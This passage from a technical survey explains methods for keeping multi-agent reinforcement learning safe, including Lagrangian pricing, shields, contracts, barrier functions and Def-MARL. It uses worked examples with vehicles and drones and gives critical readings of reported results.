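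Here, though, there is no fixed budget. Congestion only lowers the reward, so the devices may overload the server if the benefits are large enough. The revised limits converge to a local optimum of an approximate objective, in which each device faces the average number of other users rather than the actual number. Fox and colleagues prove that the approximation is exact if congestion grows linearly with the number of users and each device is equally likely to use the server at every step. Suppose instead that two devices each use it on every other step. If they pick the same steps, their use always overlaps, while the approximation assumes it overlaps half the time. Solar-powered devices that charge at the same hours could easily fall into such a pattern.

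In tests on small artificial problems, the method did better than independent learning at every team size. MAPPO fell behind as the number of devices grew, although with 10 devices it reached a similar result after about six times as much training. Fox and colleagues leave open how the devices would exchange their limits, but suggest either broadcasts from the server or consensus. With broadcasts, the server would act partly as a coordinator.

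### When a common price is not enough

Even a correct common multiplier can divide the burden badly if agents affect each other. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor, one of them with an urgent package. If both face the same penalty for a collision, both may wait. The paper's method, LiRA, keeps a common multiplier $\lambda$ that follows the total cost but gives agent $i$ its own multiplier $N\lambda\rho_i$, where the responsibility shares $\rho_i$ add up to 1. If the robot without the urgent package has the larger share, it gives way.

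To choose the shares, LiRA saves the current state of training, runs several short trial continuations from it, and shifts the shares in the direction that increases the agents' total reward. It then discards the trials and continues training with the new shares. Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four tasks with 3 to 400 agents. Total reward was up to 29% higher than with equal shares or separate multipliers. Costs stayed within budget in the energy and driving tasks, but in the inventory task with 400 agents, LiRA reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

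In a problem that separates completely, unequal prices should not help once the agents have learned well. For the two buildings with different insulation, any unequal pair of prices that still cuts use by 5 units causes more discomfort than equal prices. But unequal prices can compensate for poor learning. In the energy task, LiRA raised the penalty on two buildings that were cooling too much, and they became more comfortable while the district used less electricity. Both improvements were available at any price, so those buildings had not yet learned to act in their own interest.

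LiRA needs the total cost, every agent's reward and a way to rewind the whole team's training, so agents that can communicate only with their neighbours could not run it in its present form.

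## Constraints that must hold at every step, including during learning

Lagrange multipliers, whether equal or unequal, enforce limits only on average, so a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day can have ten collisions a day and still meet a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip.

A limit of zero is the right requirement, but multiplier methods handle it badly. Collision costs are never negative, so the multiplier can only rise. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, point out that the policy's gradient grows with the multiplier, which makes training unstable. A limit of zero also leaves no slack, which most of the convergence theorems need.

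### How much warning two vehicles need

Two vehicles drive towards each other at 10 m/s each. Each can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs $10^2/(2\times5)=10$ m to stop. To stop with a gap of at least 3 m, both have to start braking while they are still 23 m apart. If a warning takes 0.1 s per hop, the vehicles get 2 m closer during each hop, so a warning that travels $k$ hops has to start when they are at least $23+2k$ metres apart. If their sensors have a range of 30 m, the warning can travel three hops (29 m) but not four (31 m).

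Three hops are enough for a request, a reply and a confirmation between neighbours, but not for consensus. The 34 rounds of averaging on the ring of 10 would take 3.4 seconds, so the vehicles would have to start 91 m apart, or about 7 km apart on the ring of 100. Speed has a larger effect, because braking distance grows with its square. At 11.6 m/s, braking alone takes the whole 30 m and leaves no time for any message.

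Agents therefore have to settle most questions in advance and leave only quick local checks for the moment of danger.

### Shields and how to split them

A shield blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. The designer computes it before training from a simplified model, which must cover every way the safety-relevant situation can change but can leave out rewards. The computation starts with all states that are not themselves unsafe. It then removes every state in which no action is certain to keep the system within the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In each remaining state, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in the set. For the two vehicles, the unsafe states are those with a gap below 3 m, but the computation also removes the state in which they are 20 m apart at full speed, because braking would come too late.

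A shield makes any policy safe, as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes, so it protects agents during learning as well as deployment. But this protection is only as reliable as the model, and a central shield has to check the joint action. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) states that the computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. The paper instead divides the state space into regions, each with its own shield, which agents join and leave as they cross the borders.

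*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives an algorithm that splits a central shield into local ones that need no messages. Suppose two vehicles reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can go or wait. The only unsafe combination is both going. The algorithm starts with one safe joint action, say both waiting, and then tries to add actions one at a time. It lets the first vehicle go, because the second can so far only wait, but it then can't let the second go, because both might go at once. The first vehicle therefore has the right of way, and the second must wait whatever the first does.

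Each agent must also be able to work out the shield's next internal state without knowing what the others did. This can fail if, for example, agents control separate valves and see only the water flow. A dry pipe may mean that a teammate closed its valve, or that no water happened to arrive. The algorithm rejects actions that would create this ambiguity.

Melcer and colleagues prove that the local shields together enforce everything the central shield does. Melcer (2024) reports in a poster that agents with local shields had no collisions during training or evaluation in grid-world collision-avoidance tests, compared with thousands during training without a shield. The agents need no coordinator once they are running, but the designer must first compute a central shield, and all agents must observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions.

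### When agents see different things

Whether local shields exist is undecidable in general if agents have different observations. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an algorithm that always stops but sometimes reports failure even though a shield may exist.

Choices that are safe in each state separately may be incompatible across states. In one example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only the first agent can tell the states apart. The shield can fix the second agent's action in both states and let the first adapt. If it fixes the first agent's action instead, the second would have to act differently in two states that look identical to it. The number of possible combinations of choices grows exponentially with the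 number of states, so the algorithm uses a solver for logical formulas to search them.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each local shield a memory. The shield tracks every state of the whole system that is consistent with what its agent has observed, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. In one example, memory is enough for two agents that observe nothing to reach their targets safely. They follow a fixed sequence of moves, much like the policies with a shared clock in an earlier section.

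Yang and Yoshida tested two shields on small grids, with agents that picked at random among the permitted actions. The cautious shield used one rule for all observations, and the permissive one distinguished between them. On a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, three agents had only seven free cells between them:

| Shield | Viewing radius | Runs with a collision | Runs in which a shield had no safe action to offer | Runs in which all agents reached their targets |
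|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Cautious | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Permissive | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield prevents collisions mostly by keeping the agents still. The permissive shield lets them move, but with a short view it often runs out of safe actions. A real vehicle would still have to do something, so these failures are unresolved dangers. Extending the view by one cell removes almost all of them, which suggests that better sensing can help more than a more sophisticated shield.

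### Promises between agents

On the bridge, Melcer and colleagues' algorithm gives the right of way to whichever vehicle it processes first, so an empty lorry may cross before the ambulance. A more cautious rule, which permits an action only if it is safe whatever the others do, is worse because neither vehicle ever crosses.

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use a contract that assigns one obligation to each agent, such as "the second vehicle always waits". Together, the obligations must imply the team's safety requirement. Before training, an algorithm checks the whole contract at once by looking for a set of states, including the starting state, in which every agent has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions keeps the team in the set without breaking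 any obligation. If it finds one, each agent can rely on the others to meet their obligations, even though they also rely on it to meet its own.

In one benchmark, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates so a third can run through. Without promises, the runner can never enter safely, because a holder might step off at any moment. It can enter if the holders promise to stay on the plates until it reaches the goal. In three of the six benchmarks, including this one, no set of independent local shields could enforce the full safety requirement. Where independent local shields were possible, contracts earned more reward than those shields did and approached the result of a learner with central control.

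During training, the method tries each certified contract for a block of episodes and increasingly favours those with the highest recent team return. It changes contracts only between episodes, so Adalat and colleagues can prove that every episode is safe, including the first. They do not prove that the search settles on the best contract, and the candidates may not include one that permits the best safe policy.

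Running this search without a coordinator would be risky, because all agents have to switch contracts at the same time. If each vehicle on the bridge follows the contract in which the other one waits, both go. Agents could avoid this by passing messages between episodes to agree on the next contract, provided that none starts the next episode before it knows which contract was chosen.

Hard constraints remove one difficulty that average limits cause. If the state records everything the safety requirement depends on, the requirement only rules out some joint actions. Adalat and colleagues note that a deterministic joint policy is then optimal in the finite, fully observable problems they study, so the agents don't need a shared source of randomness.

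### Barrier functions on a graph of neighbours

Shields need a finite list of states, which is awkward for positions and speeds. A control barrier function replaces the list with a number $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must choose actions for which

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

If $h$ starts at or above zero, it can never fall below zero. A filter based on this condition searches for the smallest change to the agent's intended action that makes the action satisfy the condition.

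Let $h$ be the distance between the two vehicles minus the 3 m gap and both stopping distances. When the vehicles are 30 m apart and each moving at 10 m/s, $h$ is $30-3-20=7$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and steps of 0.1 s, $h$ may fall no lower than 6.3 in the next step. It would fall to 5 if neither vehicle braked, so the filter makes both brake at about 3.2 m/s². With $\alpha=0.3$, the limit is 4.9, so the filter does not yet intervene.

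If only one vehicle brakes, $h$ falls to 6.0 even at full braking, which violates the condition for $\alpha=0.1$. A local filter therefore needs the positions and speeds of neighbouring agents, a model of how they move, and a rule for how much of the correction each agent must make.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to do the filtering. They first train the team centrally with MAPPO, ignoring safety, and then freeze its policy. A graph neural network then learns both $h$ and a correction to add to each action. This network combines information from an agent's neighbours and can handle a varying number of them. It learns the corrections by imitating an exact filter that solves a small optimisation problem at every state, so the network doesn't have to solve that problem during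 operation.

Deng and colleagues claim a guarantee of zero violations, but their own results contradict it. The barrier condition is only one term in the network's training loss, so the trained network can violate it. In a test where agents had to cover landmarks without getting too close to each other or to the boundary, the results were:

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks reached |
|---|---|---|
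| MAPPO, no constraint | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| Neural barrier function | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |

The neural filter balances safety and performance well, but MACPO had fewer violations. The figures call for some caution because they don't match the published definition of the violation rate (one minus the share of landmarks reached). The first stage of training ignores safety, so the method does not protect agents while they learn the task.

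### Def-MARL and zero violations

Def-MARL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the multiplier with a budget. The team minimises a task cost, which is the negative of its reward. Let $V^l$ be the task cost still to come and $V_i^h$ the worst value that agent $i$'s safety measure will reach, with positive values for violations. The problem is to find the smallest budget $z$ for which some policy achieves

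$$\max\Big(\max_i V_i^h,\ V^l-z\Big)\ \le\ 0.$$

If the expression is at most zero, every agent stays safe and the task cost stays within the budget. Because $z$ is subtracted, it doesn't inflate the gradient the way a growing multiplier does.

The method works as follows:

1. During central training, the agents learn a policy that takes $z$ as an input, for many random values of $z$. If the budget is generous, the safety term is the larger one and training improves safety. If the budget is tight, training reduces the task cost.
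2. At every step, the agents subtract the task cost they have just incurred from $z$.
3. In operation, each agent finds the smallest $z_i$ at which its own predicted $V_i^h$ is safe, and connected agents adopt the largest $z_i$ among them.

Agents can find this maximum over a sparse network the same way the patrolling robots combine their records. But if a message is lost, an agent may use too small a budget and put the task ahead of safety. In the simulations, agents were about equally safe whether or not they exchanged their $z_i$. Across six tasks with three agents, 97.9–99.0% of agents stayed safe throughout a run without the exchange, and 96.9–99.0% with it.

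Neither range reaches zero violations, because the guarantee requires exact value functions and policies, while the method approximates them with trained neural networks. Adding a safety margin reduces violations. On one task, the largest margin raised the share of safe agents from 93.4% to 100%, but it also raised the task cost by about a quarter.

The graphics card's memory limited central training to 16 agents. But a policy trained with eight agents still kept 99.5% of the agents safe in a team of 512 at the same density, which means that two or three agents violated the constraint in a typical run.

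Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on small drones. Three drones passed through a narrow corridor and covered their goals without a violation in all 16 runs. A decentralised planner that predicts its neighbours' motion succeeded in 62.5% of runs, even though it had the advantage of assigned goals. With seven drones, Def-MARL succeeded in all nine runs. Such evidence from real hardware is rare, but 16 successes out of 16 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. Def-MARL doesn't account for noise or communication delays, and nothing blocks unsafe actions during training.

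### A peak constraint that is only penalised

DePAint, which needs no coordinator even during training, handles both a limit on each step, called a peak constraint, and a limit on the long-run average, called an average constraint. For example, a delivery drone may have a speed limit at every moment and an energy budget for the whole trip. Hassan and colleagues combine the two by subtracting a large number $M$ from an agent's average-constraint score at every step that breaks the peak constraint. They choose $M$ larger than the greatest possible surplus of that score over its threshold, and argue that any peak violation therefore also breaks the average constraint.

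This argument works for a single run with a violation at the first step, but the constraint applies to an expected, discounted score. Suppose the threshold is 10, the maximum score is 30, and $M$ is 21. A policy that would otherwise score 15 but breaks the peak constraint at the first step of one run in ten loses only 2.1 points on average, so it still meets the threshold with 12.9. Later violations lower the score even less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 300 lowers it by about 1 point, even if it happens in every run.

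DePAint therefore penalises peak violations but does not rule them out. In the experiments, the peak constraint required the agents to stay inside a box. Hassan and colleagues plot the reward and the average-constraint score but do not report how often agents left the box.

### Learning without trying everything

Convergence proofs often require agents to keep trying every action in every state, as the theorem for the networked actor-critic does. If some of those actions violate a constraint, an agent cannot meet this requirement and also satisfy the constraint at every step. Even if it takes a dangerous action with a probability of only 0.001, an agent that makes ten decisions per second will take that action about 36 times an hour.

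A shield can remove dangerous actions from the problem, so that a proof can require agents to try every remaining action without compromising safety. The agents can then at best learn the best policy that the shield permits, and they must still be able to reach any remaining state from any other, which a deadlock would prevent. Agents can also learn from actions that the shield blocks. In the 2022 method of Melcer and colleagues, the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the agent also trains on an artificial record of its original choice with a penalty added.

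All this requires knowing beforehand what is dangerous. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead learn the shield, without a model or a safety specification, in environments that every agent can fully observe. But such a shield cannot reliably block the first dangerous action, because nothing has yet marked it as dangerous.

There is a proof of safe exploration for a much simpler setting, the linear bandit, where agents face the same decision in every round and there is no changing state. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Linear Bandits with Safety Constraints* (Amani and Thrampoulidis, 2020), each agent on a network chooses a vector of settings $x$ in each round. The agents observe noisy values of the reward and cost, which are both linear in $x$ with unknown coefficients. Each agent's cost must stay at or below a limit $c$ in every round.

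The Safe-DLUCB algorithm starts from a known safe action. The agents pool their measurements by averaging with neighbours. Each agent then works out which cost coefficients are still plausible and considers only actions that would be safe under all of them. Suppose the limit is 6 and running one heater at its known safe setting costs 4. If the plausible cost of a second heater is between 1 and 3 per unit, the agent may turn it up to 2/3 of a unit. Once the range has narrowed to 0.9–1.1, it may go up to 1.8. Among the permitted actions, the agent picks the one with the highest plausible reward.

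With high probability, every action by every agent in the whole run is safe. The shortfall in reward over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{NT}$, apart from logarithms, which is the same order as without the constraint. Safety multiplies the main term of the bound by

$$\frac{2}{c-c_0}+1,$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of the known safe action. With a slack of 1, this factor is 3, and with a slack of 0.1, it is 21.

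Slow communication reduces these agents' reward but doesn't make them less safe. When measurements arrive late, the agents have fewer to work with, so more coefficients remain plausible and the agents stay more cautious. Amani and Thrampoulidis also speed up the averaging by combining the results of successive rounds. With five settings per action, their formula gives a delay of about 12 rounds on the ring of 10 and 163 on the ring of 100, much less than with plain averaging.

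The theorem assumes that the agents know a safe action and its exact cost, a bound on the noise, and the mixing matrix of a fixed, connected network. It also assumes that each agent's cost depends only on its own action, so it covers heaters but not vehicles that can hit each other. Amani and Thrampoulidis leave changing networks and nonlinear costs open. The method of Alatur and colleagues for constrained Markov potential games handles states and coupled costs. It keeps every policy's expected cost within the limit during learning, but the cost of a single run can still exceed it.

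### Filters that react too late

The barrier condition protects a pair of vehicles only if $h$ is at or above zero when they first detect each other. If one comes round a corner 20 m away at 10 m/s, $h$ starts at −3, and no filter can prevent them from coming closer than the minimum gap. The vehicles therefore have to slow down before they detect each other. If they can see only 20 m ahead and a warning takes one hop, both must drive at no more than 8.7 m/s.

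The theorem for DSPD allows a window of any fixed length, but a changing network needs a stricter condition. Over a window of 25 steps of 0.1 s, or 2.5 s, the two vehicles get 50 m closer. Some shields merge when agents come close. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* describes one such approach, in which nearby agents exchange their planned trajectories, but it works only if messages arrive immediately and the motion is deterministic.

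*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (Galliera, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for drones that have to keep two moving targets connected by radio. Each drone steers towards a nearby setpoint and provably stays within a fixed region around it. Before moving the setpoint, the drone checks whether its new region would overlap that of any drone in communication range. If so, it keeps the old setpoint.

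The drones are safe if they start safely and no neighbour moves its setpoint during the check. The second condition is needed because both drones might move at once. Suppose each region has a radius of 1 m, two setpoints are 3 m apart, and each drone checks whether it can move its setpoint 0.6 m towards the other. Both checks succeed, because one move alone would leave the setpoints 2.4 m apart, more than the required 2 m. But if both drones move, the setpoints end up 1.8 m apart and the regions overlap. MACPO avoids the same problem by having agents update in turn.

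A drone can ask its neighbours to hold still, but a request and a reply take 0.2 s at the delay used above. In a cluster of six drones that can all communicate with each other, each could move its setpoint only once every 1.2 s. If the neighbours change faster than that, a drone may get permission from its old neighbours and miss a new one. If a reply is missing, a hovering drone can safely stay in place, but a vehicle that needs 10 m to stop cannot.

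### Filters that block each other

Even if every filter works correctly, the team can get stuck. Galliera and colleagues note that drones may stop moving because every move towards their targets would break the safety condition. Deng and colleagues expect similar deadlocks in narrow passages. Two vehicles with identical deterministic policies at opposite ends of a bridge can wait for each other forever, because each sees a mirror image of what the other sees.

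Galliera and colleagues kept the filter on during training and gave each drone a signal when the filter intervened between it and a neighbour, so that the drones could learn to get out of deadlocks. Over 100 test episodes, these drones achieved 50.1% coverage, a measure of how well they kept the targets connected, compared with 37.6% for drones trained without the filter. Results varied considerably between episodes, with standard deviations of 13 and 17 percentage points.

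Training the drones to avoid triggering the filter reduced interventions but made them worse at the task. With a penalty for interventions, the average number fell from 20 to 15 per episode and coverage fell to 45.0%. When an intervention also ended the training episode, the number fell to about 10, but coverage was only 10.9%. Frequent interventions are therefore not always a sign of a bad policy.

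A fixed right of way prevents the two vehicles on the bridge from blocking each other, but in heavy traffic the vehicle with lower priority may never get to cross. Local priority rules can also form a cycle. If four vehicles arrive at a crossing together and each gives way to the one on its right, none of them moves. The vehicles can detect this deadlock by sending a message along the chain of who is waiting for whom. If the message returns to its sender, here after four hops, there is a deadlock, and the vehicle with the lowest identifier can go first. The vehicles have time for these messages because they are standing still, whereas they would not have had time while approaching each other at 20 m/s.
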